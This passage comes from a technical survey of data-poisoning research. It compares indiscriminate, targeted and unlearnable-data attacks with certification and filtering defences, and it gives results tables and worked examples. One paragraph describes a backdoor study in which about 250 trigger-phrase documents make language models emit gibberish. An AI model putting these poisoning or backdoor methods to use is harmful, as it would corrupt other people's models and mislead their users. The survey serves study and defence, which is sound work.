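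where the attacker evaluates the derivatives at the current parameters and finds H⁻¹b with the conjugate gradient method. With one training step per round, this is a single-loop method much like that of Hong and colleagues, although the step sizes are constant and the linear system has its own inner loop. By default, Lu and colleagues take 20 training steps per round, because a real system would train its model to convergence.

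Earlier indiscriminate attacks mostly optimised one poison point at a time. TGDA uses a generator, a second neural network that takes ordinary training images with their labels and alters the images but not the labels. The outer variable is the generator's weights, so one update changes all the poison images together and the running time doesn't grow with their number. Before the attack, the generator learns to reproduce its input, which keeps the poison images looking like ordinary ones. Without this pretraining, the accuracy drop for the small neural network on MNIST was only 0.57 points.

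The attacker knows the training data, the model and the training procedure, but not the test images. Lu and colleagues split the original training images into 70% for training and 30% for validation, then added poison equal to 3% of the training part, or 1,260 images for MNIST and 1,050 for CIFAR-10. The table gives the accuracy drops on MNIST, where the classifiers' accuracies without poisoning were 92.35%, 98.04% and 99.13%.

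| Attack | Logistic regression | Small neural network | Convolutional network | Hours for the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 1.52 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Min-max | 2.55 | −0.03 | −0.42 | 63 |
| Improved min-max | 2.79 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 246 |
| Back-gradient | 2.53 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 2,153 |
| TGDA | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 | 75 |

Several attacks do about equally well on logistic regression, but only TGDA noticeably harms the networks. Back-gradient optimisation, which had damaged classifiers trained on 1,000 digits, needed about 90 days of computing to lower the convolutional network's accuracy by 0.09 points. The size of the training set partly explains this. When Lu and colleagues enlarged the training set for a problem of distinguishing two digits, keeping the poison at 3%, both the back-gradient attack and Biggio and colleagues' SVM attack became less effective.

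The attack in the min-max row avoids the hypergradient by raising the loss on the poisoned training set instead of on validation data, so both levels share one loss. The term that passes through the trained parameters then vanishes, because the training loss has zero gradient at its minimum. The attacker no longer needs H, but this loss can be high simply because the poison is hard to fit. The convolutional network became slightly more accurate under this attack. Lu and colleagues' own attack also had almost no effect when they gave it the shared loss, even on logistic regression.

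On CIFAR-10, TGDA lowered the accuracy of a small convolutional network by 4.29 points from 69.44%, and that of ResNet-18, a standard deep network, by 5.54 points from 94.95%. The attack on ResNet-18 took 162 hours on eight graphics processors. Lu and colleagues also adapted MetaPoison for the same purpose, and it lowered the two networks' accuracy by 1.13 and 2.05 points, respectively. These reductions were large for 2022, when Lu and colleagues knew of no earlier indiscriminate attack on anything harder than MNIST or CIFAR-10, and many earlier tests had used only small subsets of those datasets.

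The drop in accuracy grew with the attacker's budget, but for large budgets it stayed far below the share of poison added, even when the attacker added as many poison images as there were clean ones. Poison made against logistic regression or the small network had little effect on other models, but poison made against the convolutional network worked on all three.

Lu and colleagues also varied the number of steps in each round, which is directly relevant to the choice between single and double loops. The table gives the drops on MNIST after retraining.

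| Attacker steps | Training steps | Logistic regression | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.38 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 20 | 2.79 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 1 | 3.06 | 1.71 |
| 20 | 20 | 2.57 | 1.19 |

If the model never trains on the poison, the attack fails. Alternating one attacker step with one training step achieves 85% of the default's effect on logistic regression and two thirds of it on the network, with far fewer training steps. Taking 20 attacker steps per training step works best but needs ten times as much computation as the default. Lu and colleagues attribute its success to better optimisation of the outer problem. This can't be the whole explanation, because 20 steps of each kind should solve both problems well but did worse than the default. The runs also use different amounts of computation, so we can't tell from the table which schedule an attacker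 with a fixed amount of computing time should choose.

### A different inverse at the same budget

Liao and colleagues kept TGDA's generator and protocol but replaced the conjugate gradient solver with KFAC, the layer-by-layer approximation of the curvature. They also tested BOME, which uses no second derivatives, and label flipping, which changes each label k to 10 − k. Every attacker had a 3% budget, and the results are averages over five runs.

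| | Logistic regression, MNIST | Multilayer network, MNIST | Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 92.34% | 98.02% | 64.30% |
| Drop with TGDA | 2.78 (0.7 hours) | 1.48 (7.3 hours) | 2.04 (21.5 hours) |
| Drop with KFAC | 5.40 (0.4 hours) | 3.99 (3.2 hours) | 3.44 (6.2 hours) |
| Drop with BOME | 2.22 (0.4 hours) | 1.63 (3.0 hours) | 2.15 (5.9 hours) |
| Drop with label flipping | 1.52 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

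KFAC is stronger than TGDA on all three models and two to three and a half times as fast on the two networks. The share of test images that the multilayer network misclassifies rises from about 2% to 6%. The variation between runs is below 0.1 points throughout, much smaller than these differences. BOME takes about as long as KFAC but does roughly the same damage as TGDA.

The cruder approximation of the curvature gives the stronger attack, possibly because the conjugate gradient method needs H to have only positive curvature, or because it stops after a limited number of steps. The limited number of steps is the more likely cause for logistic regression, whose training loss is convex and so has no negative curvature. Many pixels at the edge of an MNIST image are blank in almost every example, so the loss has hardly any curvature in the corresponding weights.

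Liao and colleagues didn't measure how accurate either gradient was in this experiment, and the step size could also explain the result. The two solvers return vectors of different magnitudes, so the same step size can move the generator by different amounts. A fair test of the gradients alone would tune the step size separately for each solver.

Comparisons between papers are riskier still. The rerun of TGDA agrees with the original on MNIST to within 0.02 points. On CIFAR-10, the original accuracy drop was 4.29 points from a clean accuracy of 69.44%, while the drop in the rerun was 2.04 points from 64.30%. KFAC's drop of 3.44 points is clearly larger than the rerun's, but smaller than the one Lu and colleagues reported for TGDA four years earlier. At least one relevant setting differs. Lu and colleagues used a step size of 0.01 for the attacker and 0.1 for the classifier, while Liao and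 colleagues used 0.1 for the attacker and 0.01 for the classifier, so the poison in the rerun could move much faster relative to the model.

### Gradients through the whole training run

By March 2025, Engstrom and colleagues had achieved far larger accuracy drops on CIFAR-10 with metagradient descent. They compute the exact gradient of a complete training run with REPLAY, their method for recovering earlier training states, and use that gradient to change the data.

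Their attacker can change 1,000 of the 40,000 training images, or 2.5%. These are the first 1,000 in a shuffled training set, so the attacker doesn't choose which images to poison. The attacker can change each image completely, as long as pixel values stay in the valid range, and can replace its label with any mixture of the ten classes. Another 10,000 images are used for validation and 10,000 for testing.

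Each step of the attack has four parts. The attacker

1. trains a new model from random weights on the current data, in a new random order;
2. measures its loss on a random batch of validation images;
3. computes the gradient of this loss with respect to every poisoned image through the entire training run;
4. moves each poisoned value by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, and cuts it back to the valid range.

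Engstrom and colleagues found that the attack lowered test accuracy from 92% to 78%, while the strongest earlier attack they tested left it at 91%. They point out that a single-layer network reaches 83% on clean CIFAR-10.

Each step of the attack starts with a newly initialised model, so the attack tests the poison on a retrained model each time. The poison can't depend on the details of any single training run, because each gradient comes from a different one. The drop to 78% was therefore measured on models with new seeds.

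Engstrom and colleagues computed the poison using a metasmooth training routine, which they had modified to make its gradients useful. When they trained on the poisoned data with the corresponding standard routine, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. About 70% of the effect remained, even though the two routines differ in pooling, the order of layers and the scale of the final output. However, both routines train closely related versions of ResNet-9, and Engstrom and colleagues didn't test the poison on a substantially different architecture. An attacker who doesn't know what kind of network the victim will use can't rely on the poison transferring as well.

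The earlier attack in the comparison is Gradient Cancelling, which Lu, Kamath and Yu published in 2023. The attacker first looks for inaccurate parameters close to the clean ones, then looks for poison that makes the training gradient zero at those parameters. This avoids differentiating through training, but it doesn't guarantee that a new model will end up at those parameters, because training could stop at many other points. Lu, Kamath and Yu reported larger drops in accuracy than Engstrom and colleagues, who attribute the difference to their own requirement that every poisoned pixel have a valid value.

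The improvement "by an order of magnitude" that Engstrom and colleagues claim holds against one attack under one constraint. The factor is about 2.6 when compared with the 5.54 points that TGDA achieved on ResNet-18 in its original test, though the networks, budgets and protocols differ. TGDA also left the labels correct, which limits what an attack can do.

The gap suggests that the small effects of earlier attacks came at least partly from poor gradients rather than from natural robustness in deep networks. Curvature at the current parameters describes small shifts of a minimum, while a gradient through the whole run also includes the poison's influence on early training, when the network settles into one of many solutions. But the metagradient attack also differs from TGDA in that it optimises each image directly, may change labels, and uses a fresh model at every step. An experiment that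 changed only the gradient would separate the causes. Liao and colleagues came closer to that design when they replaced one solver with another, and the drop for the multilayer network more than doubled.

### Linear classifiers without the nested problem

In *The Hammer and the Nut* (2021), Cinà, Vascon and colleagues ask whether an attacker needs bilevel optimisation against a linear classifier. They observe that a linear boundary can't bend around mislabelled points in the middle of a class, so fitting them means misclassifying correctly labelled examples nearby.

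Their attacker picks a class to contaminate and a false label. They then look for a point where images of the chosen class are most densely concentrated, and add it under the false label. A sum of Gaussian bumps, one around each validation image of that class, gives an estimate of the density at a candidate point p:

density(p) ∝ Σ exp(−‖p − xᵢ‖²/h).

The width h is the average distance between pairs of images in the class. To save computation, the attacker builds p as a weighted sum of a few randomly chosen images and adjusts only the weights. This leaves about 15 variables for MNIST instead of 784 pixels, and about 30 for CIFAR-10 instead of 3,072. The attacker needs neither the training set nor a trained model.

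Cinà and colleagues compared the heuristic with bilevel attacks on SVMs and logistic regression, using pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The training sets had only 400 images for MNIST and 300 for CIFAR-10, and the attacks added up to 100 and 75 poison points respectively. The heuristic lowered accuracy about as much as the bilevel attacks did, and more when the classifiers were weakly regularised. The table gives the times for the largest budget, under the stronger of two levels of regularisation.

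| Task and classifier | Bilevel attack | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST 4 against 0, SVM | 123 seconds | 11 seconds |
| MNIST 4 against 0, logistic regression | 261 seconds | 11 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 frog against ship, SVM | 116 seconds | 7 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 frog against ship, logistic regression | 16,851 seconds | 9 seconds |

In the last row, the bilevel attack takes more than four and a half hours and the heuristic nine seconds.

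An exact solution of the bilevel problem does at least as well as any heuristic on the attacker's objective. When the heuristic does better, either the bilevel solver has stopped at a poor local solution or its objective, a loss on validation images, is an imperfect proxy for test accuracy. In a two-dimensional illustration, Cinà and colleagues show that the objective of the bilevel attack is highest far from the dense region where the heuristic puts its points. The experiment therefore shows that the available solvers are not worth the computation they need on these small linear problems, but it doesn't measure how far either attack is from the true optimum.

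It is also unclear whether the shortcut extends to neural networks. A network can fit isolated mislabelled points and leave its predictions elsewhere almost unchanged. In Lu and colleagues' most extreme test, the attacker added as many mislabelled digits as there were clean ones. The small neural network lost 0.1 points of accuracy and the convolutional network 0.07. Cinà and colleagues choose their points more carefully than an attacker who flips labels at random, but their attack relies on the same weakness, and they leave nonlinear classifiers to future work.

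### Making a whole data set useless

Simple methods also do well when the attacker can slightly alter every training image and wants to make the whole data set useless for training. Researchers call such data "unlearnable".

Liao and colleagues compared four bilevel methods on this task with plain error minimisation, which Huang, Ma and colleagues introduced in *Unlearnable Examples* (2021). The bilevel methods used a generator to alter the images and a small convolutional network as the learner. Liao and colleagues then trained new networks on the altered CIFAR-10 images and tested them on clean ones, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

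| Method | ResNet-18 | Convolutional network | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 92.36% | 86.89% | – |
| stocBiO | 84.92% | 75.13% | 6.7 hours |
| Conjugate gradient | 78.23% | 57.32% | 11.5 hours |
| BOME | 48.09% | 26.34% | 2.2 hours |
| KFAC | 42.33% | 22.96% | 3.8 hours |
| Error minimisation | 32.71% | 21.83% | Under half an hour |

stocBiO approximates the inverse Hessian with a short Neumann series. Among the three methods that use second derivatives, the results follow the order we would expect from the errors in the inverse on badly conditioned problems. BOME doesn't fit this pattern. It beats both iterative solvers without second derivatives, so the accuracy of the inverse is only part of the story.

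More strikingly, error minimisation beats them all. It alternates between training a network on the altered images and changing the images to lower the training loss further. This harms the network because the changes become a very easy clue to each image's label, and the network learns the clue instead of the content of the pictures. Clean test images lack the clue, so the network does badly on them.

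Formally, the method solves

minimise g(x, y) over both x and y.

The data and the parameters are both chosen to minimise the same objective, so the bilevel problem reduces to a single-level one. The attacker needs only the gradient of the training loss with respect to the pixels for a fixed model, not a hypergradient. In the running example, minimising f over both variables gave a useless answer because the learner had its own objective. Here, training the model minimises the shared objective over the parameters.

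Another difficulty for the bilevel methods is that minus the validation loss has no lower bound and its gradients can explode. The generator framework that Liao and colleagues used therefore replaces it with a loss that is lowest when the network spreads its probability evenly over all the wrong labels. They also allowed each pixel to change by up to 25/255 of its range, and found that most of the bilevel methods failed to make effective changes below this limit. The simple method was faster and stronger even in this setting, where the bilevel methods could work.

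This shortcut works only if the attacker controls nearly all the data. With a 3% budget, the clean images still force the network to learn the real content, and easy clues on the other images do no harm. Lu and colleagues make a similar distinction, noting that adding poison to a clean training set can never alter all of it.

### Gradient matching and fixed documents

For targeted attacks, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) found a way round the nested problem in *Witches' Brew*. They train a network on clean data once and keep its parameters fixed while they make the poison. Let b be the gradient of the attacker's loss on the target image with the false label, and let p be the training gradient from the poisoned images, both with respect to the parameters. The attacker changes the images slightly to minimise

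1 − b·p / (‖b‖ ‖p‖).

This is zero when the two gradients point the same way. A small training step of size η along −p changes the attacker's loss by about −ηb·p, so when the gradients align, the victim lowers that loss by fitting the poison. The method needs mixed derivatives with respect to the pixels and parameters, but not an inverse Hessian or unrolled training.

Gradient matching sets the direction of the poisoned gradient but not its magnitude. In the running example at y = 1, b is −2 and the poisoned point contributes the gradient 1 − x. These have the same sign for every x above 1, so x = 1.1 and x = 3 satisfy the matching objective equally well. For images, the limit on pixel changes sets a scale, and many poisoned images together can push the model far enough.

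The method also assumes that an alignment computed at the clean parameters persists through a new training run from random weights. The main evidence offered for this is a set of experiments that changed the predicted label of chosen images for networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million images. Indiscriminate attacks of the time worked at a far smaller scale. In 2022, Lu and colleagues knew of no study of gradient matching as a way to lower overall accuracy.

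Backdoor attacks may not require optimisation. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study of language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents to the training data that combined ordinary text, a fixed trigger phrase and a string of random words or word fragments. The trained models produced gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally without it.

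About 250 such documents were enough at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attackers wrote the documents to a fixed recipe and did not use gradients to improve them. For this kind of attack, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data.

Neither result shows that bilevel methods are unnecessary for lowering accuracy in general, because backdoor and targeted attacks have easier aims. A backdoor trigger is absent from the clean data, so no clean example contradicts the new behaviour, and a model can learn it while keeping its other behaviour. A targeted attack has to overcome the effect of the clean data on the prediction for one image, but can leave the model's other predictions unchanged. An indiscriminate attack has to cause errors on images that resemble thousands of correctly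 labelled training examples, and each extra clean example makes that harder.

The experiments fit this explanation. With a 1% budget, MetaPoison often changed the predicted label of one image, but with 3% its adapted version lowered overall accuracy by only one or two points. Gradient matching works well enough with the model fixed at its clean parameters, whereas TGDA without any training steps had almost no effect.

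The argument is strongest for small budgets and deep networks, where the attacks that accounted for how the model responds to the poison did the most damage. The attacks Lu and colleagues tested that needed less computation did almost no damage there. These results don't prove that no good shortcut exists. Gradient Cancelling may be one, but its performance appears to depend heavily on which pixel values the attacker may use. Liao and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10 includes only one simple alternative, label flipping, which is a weak baseline for a method that takes six hours.

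## Exact solutions, certificates and defences on small learners

The damage done by a gradient attack is only a lower bound on the worst damage possible within the budget, because a gradient method can stop at a local optimum, as in the cubic example. A defender who has seen only such attacks can therefore greatly underestimate the worst case. Engstrom and colleagues' attack, for instance, did far more damage than the strongest earlier one they tried.

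An upper limit on the damage from poisoning must hold for every allowed poison. Suppose we can find a set Θ that contains all the parameters that training could return on any allowed data. Θ may also contain other models, so its worst model is at least as bad as the worst that poisoning can produce. If Θ has a simple shape, bounding how bad its worst model can be is much easier than searching through all the possible data sets. This bound is a certificate that no attack within the budget can do more damage.

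### Replacing each parameter by an interval

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, build such a set with a method called Abstract Gradient Training (AGT). AGT follows an ordinary training run but keeps a lower and an upper limit for each parameter. At the start, both limits equal the parameter's initial value. For each batch of data, AGT then

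1. computes limits on the model's output for each example, given any parameters within their intervals and any allowed change to the example;
2. passes these limits backwards through the model to get limits on each example's gradient;
3. combines them into limits on the average gradient, assuming that the attacker alters the n examples that matter most;
4. updates each parameter's lower limit with the highest possible gradient and its upper limit with the lowest.

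The running example shows the calculation for a single parameter. The learner starts at y = 0 with a step size of ¼, and the attacker may choose any x in [0, 2]. The training gradient is 2y − 1 − x, so at y = 0 it lies between −3 and −1. After one step, y lies between 0.25 and 0.75. The attacker can reach the lower end by choosing x = 0 and the upper end by choosing x = 2.

In the second step, the lowest possible gradient is −2.5, at y = 0.25 and x = 2, and the highest is 0.5, at y = 0.75 and x = 0. The new limits are 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125 and 0.75 + 0.625 = 1.375. So AGT certifies that no attack can push the estimate above 1.375 after two steps. This limit is valid but higher than the 1.125 an attacker can actually reach, because AGT adds a step computed at y = 0.25 to a starting point of y = 0.75, and no single training run can have both values of y at the same step.

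The error compounds because each step multiplies the interval's width by 1.5 and adds 0.5. The width after t steps is therefore 1.5ᵗ − 1, which is about 57 after ten steps, while the true range is never wider than 1. The intervals grow even though real training steps in this example halve the distance to the minimiser. Accordingly, Sosnin and colleagues found that useful certificates often require larger batches, or fewer passes through the data, than usual.

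AGT loses accuracy in another way on models with several parameters, because it picks the n worst examples separately for each parameter. Suppose that altering one example can raise the first entry of the gradient by 3, and altering another can raise the second entry by 3. An attacker who may alter only one example can make only one of these changes, but AGT allows for both at once. It also allows n altered examples in every batch instead of n in the whole data set.

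An attacker who can replace examples with arbitrary ones could introduce an example with an unlimited gradient. The learner therefore has to clip every entry of each example's gradient to between −κ and κ, so that n replacements can add at most nκ to any entry of the summed gradient. The certificate covers only learners that train with this clipping.

### What AGT certifies

AGT certifies a classifier's prediction by computing an interval for each class's score. If the lowest possible score for one class exceeds the highest for every other class, no allowed poison can change the prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test examples whose prediction is both correct and certified. The whole procedure usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training.

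Sosnin and colleagues first certified small networks that predict household electricity consumption. With one hidden layer of 50 neurons and batches of 10,000 examples, the limits on the error remained informative even when the attacker could alter every training example by up to a fixed amount. Wider and deeper networks had looser limits, and a higher learning rate made the limits loosen faster. Larger batches tightened them, because a fixed number of poisoned examples then has less weight in the average gradient.

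A second test used retinal scans and a small convolutional network that had already learned to separate healthy from diseased eyes without seeing the rarest disease. Its last dense layer then trained on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them from the missing disease and possibly poisoned. The certified accuracy fell to the original model's accuracy when the attacker could mislabel about 600 of the 3,000 suspect scans per batch. The same happened when the attacker could instead alter about 500 of those scans by more than 0.02 per feature. Beyond these limits, the certificate can't guarantee that training on the new scans is better than not using them.

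Sosnin and colleagues also fine-tuned a network that predicts steering angles from camera images. Its certified error rose with the number of poisoned labels, and how fast it rose depended strongly on how much an attacker could change each label. In both image tasks, they trained only the final dense layers on data that might be poisoned, so these results don't extend to deep networks trained from scratch.

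Certificates also exist for learners designed to resist poisoning. Deep partition aggregation (DPA) splits the training data into many parts, trains a model on each and predicts the class with the most votes. A flipped label affects only one model, so n flips can move at most n votes from the winner to the runner-up, and the prediction cannot change if the winner leads by more than 2n votes. On MNIST with flipped labels, AGT never certified a higher accuracy than DPA. It outperformed randomised smoothing, a method for linear models, only when the number of flips was small. But training DPA's 3,000 models took about 20 hours, while AGT took a few seconds and certified a single model trained in the ordinary way.

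### How much the intervals overestimate

The interval calculation is loose because it forgets how the parameters at one step depend on the data used at earlier steps. Writing the whole training run as one optimisation problem keeps this information. In the running example, the first two steps become the constraints

y₁ = (1 + x)/4, y₂ = y₁/2 + (1 + x)/4, and 0 ≤ x ≤ 2.

Maximising y₂ under these constraints gives 1.125, the true limit, because the same x has to appear in both steps.

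Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference this makes in *Abstract Gradient Training*. They trained an SVM with ten parameters for 14 batches on 128 points arranged in two crescents, and let the attacker flip one label. Because there were only 128 possible flips, they could also train on every poisoned data set and find the true range of each parameter. The table gives the total width of the ten parameter intervals. An "exact program" encodes the batches without approximation, and the second column shows how many batches each program covers before reducing the result to intervals.

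| Method | Batches at a time | Total width | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1 | 339.7 | 2 |
| Linear relaxation | 14 | 207.7 | 157 |
| Exact program | 1 | 198.5 | 290 |
| Exact program | 5 | 52.2 | 54,634 |
| Exact program | 14 | 15.3 | 3,240 |

The last row is essentially exact, since for every parameter some flip reaches each end of the interval. Interval arithmetic therefore overestimates the total width by a factor of about 22. The third row comes from treating each batch exactly but reducing the result to intervals before the next one, and its total is still 13 times too wide. Most of the error therefore comes from that reduction between batches, which better arithmetic within a single training step can't fix.

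The program for the full run also took much less time than the programs for five batches. One likely reason is that it starts from known initial parameters, whereas the later five-batch programs start from wide intervals.

Even perfect intervals lose some precision, because they allow every combination of parameter values within their limits, including combinations that no flip produces. In this test, the certificate guaranteed the classifier's predictions over a slightly smaller region than the one where no flip changed them.

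### One program for the data, the training and the test

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) removes this last gap by including the test in the mixed-integer program. The program directly maximises the attacker's objective, such as the number of test errors, instead of first bounding the parameters and then working out what they could do.

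They describe the method as sound and complete. A certification method is sound if every guarantee it gives is true, and complete if it can confirm every guarantee that is true. AGT with intervals is sound but incomplete. After two steps in the running example, y is certainly below 1.2, but AGT can't confirm this because its upper limit is 1.375.

The program has a binary variable for each training example, which records whether the attacker has altered it, and the sum of these variables can't exceed n. Other variables represent the altered data and the parameters after every training step. Because the data and the parameters are both variables, the constraints that multiply them are quadratic. The program is therefore a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program, which is NP-hard to solve in general.

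Training also involves functions with a kink, such as the hinge loss, which is max(0, u) for a quantity u that depends on the model's output. With a yes-or-no variable a and known limits L ≤ u ≤ U on either side of zero, the constraints

u ≤ z ≤ u − L(1 − a) and 0 ≤ z ≤ Ua

force z to equal max(0, u). If a is 1, z equals u, and if a is 0, z equals 0.

The solver first relaxes the problem by letting a take fractional values, and how tight this relaxation is depends on the limits L and U. Suppose u = −2, so the true loss is 0. With limits of −10 and 10, a = 0.4 allows z to reach 4. With limits of −4 and 4, z is at most 1 for any a. Sosnin and colleagues take their initial limits from interval methods such as AGT and then tighten them, so their final certificate is never weaker than the one the interval method gives.

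The solver divides the problem into cases, for instance by fixing some of the yes-or-no variables. As it works, it tracks the damage done by the best attack found so far and an upper limit, computed from the relaxations, on the damage any attack could do. When the two are equal, the attack is optimal and the certificate is exact. If the solver runs out of time first, the attack still works and the limit still holds, but there is a gap between the damage achieved and the limit.

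On the iris data set, where the attacker could replace 8 of 80 training examples, tighter limits on the variables lowered the upper bound faster but barely improved the best attack. A separate search found strong attacks quickly by trying different sets of examples and retraining the model on each.

### How small the learners are

Every learner in these experiments is a single linear layer. The largest data set has 320 training examples with ten features each, and the solver had one hour per problem. On a data set of 100 points arranged in two crescents, with nine features computed from each point's position, the solver proved that an attack was optimal only for budgets of up to five flipped labels. For larger budgets it still returned a valid certificate.

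Sosnin and colleagues note that for budgets of up to about four flips, their search can prove the optimum by itself by trying every combination. Four flips out of 100 allow about 3.9 million combinations, and five allow about 75 million. On this data set, the mixed-integer program therefore extends exact answers only slightly beyond brute force.

The difficulty of finding an optimal attack depends on more than the number of altered examples. On a regression problem about the progression of diabetes, the solver found the optimal attack for an attacker who could change 50 of the 320 labels by up to 0.5. The attacker wanted to keep the training loss high throughout the run, and the optimal poison made the loss oscillate instead of settling. This problem is probably easier to solve because squared error has no kink, so the program needs no yes-or-no variables for the loss.

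Sosnin and colleagues found that the existing incomplete methods certified 0% accuracy in every setting they considered, which is no guarantee. They attribute this to their small data sets, where each poisoned example has more influence than in the earlier tests. They don't run a gradient attack on the same problems, so the experiments don't show how far such attacks fall short of the optimum, though that comparison would be easy to make on learners of this size.

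Both the exact method and AGT fix the initial parameters, the order of the data and the number of training steps. The attacker knows all three, but the certificate covers only that one training run. In the running example, the exact limit after two steps is 1.125, but a learner that trains to convergence on x = 2 reaches 1.5, which is above even the loose interval limit of 1.375. A victim who draws new random weights or trains for longer needs a new certificate. The tests of poison on freshly initialised networks deal with this variation, but they measure only particular attacks.

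### Letting the learner choose its regularisation

A defender can also change how the learner responds to poison. Most published attacks treat the learner's settings as fixed, including λ, the weight of the penalty on large parameters. In practice, the learner's owner often chooses λ using validation data, and the poison may change that choice.

*Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023) adds the choice of λ to the bilevel problem. The attacker picks the poison to maximise the model's error, while the learner's owner picks λ to minimise the loss on a small trusted validation set. Both choices are part of the outer problem, and the inner problem is training on the poisoned data with the chosen λ.

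Adding the penalty ½λy² to the training loss in the running example changes the trained estimate to y = (1 + x)/(2 + λ). If the trusted validation value is 1, the owner's best setting is λ = x − 1. This is 0 for honest data and rises to 1 when the attacker chooses x = 2, which brings the estimate back from 1.5 to 1. Fixing λ at 0 leaves the learner exposed to the attack, while fixing it at 1 lowers the estimate on honest data from 1 to 0.67.

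Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found the same pattern in logistic regression and deep networks, on image data sets including MNIST and CIFAR-10. A constant λ that is too high lowers accuracy without an attack, and one that is too low makes the model fragile under attack. Learning λ reduced the damage compared with keeping it constant, and the learned value rose with the number of poison points. In deep networks, the attack affected the later layers more, and learning a separate λ for each layer helped.

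The learned penalty cancels the poison completely in the running example, but it can't in these models because a few settings have to control many parameters. Still, the results show that attacks against a fixed λ overstate the damage to a learner that adjusts it. An earlier result, in which an attacker appeared to have complete control over which features a linear classifier selected, overstated the damage in this way.

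The experiments compute hypergradients by differentiating through training, so they may stop at local optima, as the paper acknowledges. The measured damage is again only a lower limit, and some of the apparent protection could come from the attacker's problem becoming harder to solve. The defence also needs validation data that the attacker hasn't touched. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues cite experiments on linear SVMs by Koh and co-authors, which suggest that stronger regularisation can make outlier detection less effective.

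### When filtering the data makes things worse

Another common defence is to remove suspicious training points before or during training. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026), the attacker wants to increase a regression model's error while avoiding detection. The outer problem combines the two aims, and a weight determines how much damage the attacker gives up for stealth.

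The study covers linear regression on four data sets (loans, heart disease, house prices and appliance energy use) and deep networks on the first two. Stealthier attacks did less damage to an undefended model, as expected. But against the stealthiest attacks, most of the existing defences left a larger test error than no defence at all. Even against attacks that were not designed to avoid detection, some defences helped only when the share of poisoned data was low, for instance below 15%.

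TRIM, one of these defences, repeatedly fits the model to the points with the smallest errors and ignores the rest. This assumes that poison points have larger errors than clean ones, which can fail when there is enough poison. Suppose a learner fits a line through the origin, with clean points at (1, 1) and poison points at (3, 0). With 20% poison, the fitted slope is 0.31, so the error is 0.69 on clean points and 0.92 on poison points. With 30% poison, the slope falls to 0.21, and the clean points now have the larger error, 0.79 against 0.62. In a synthetic test by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, TRIM began to miss poison points when they made up around 24% of the data, although it was given the number of poison points.

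Their own defence, BayesClean, fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives a variance for each prediction as well as a mean. It keeps only the points within a set number of standard deviations of the predicted value. The model estimates the noise from its errors on the training data. If the poisoned points are inconsistent with the clean data, these errors grow and the accepted range widens, so the defence is less likely to discard clean points. BayesClean needs neither a trusted data set nor an estimate of how many points are poisoned, but the defender must choose the number of standard deviations in advance.

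On linear regression, BayesClean did better than most other defences when more than 20–30% of the data was poisoned. When less was poisoned and the attacker ignored detection, it did about as well as they did. DUTI, which uses a small trusted data set, also did well except on house prices. Results were weaker for deep networks, where defences often increased the error. The attacker didn't know which defence the learner used, so the tests didn't measure how BayesClean would perform against an attacker who had planned for it.
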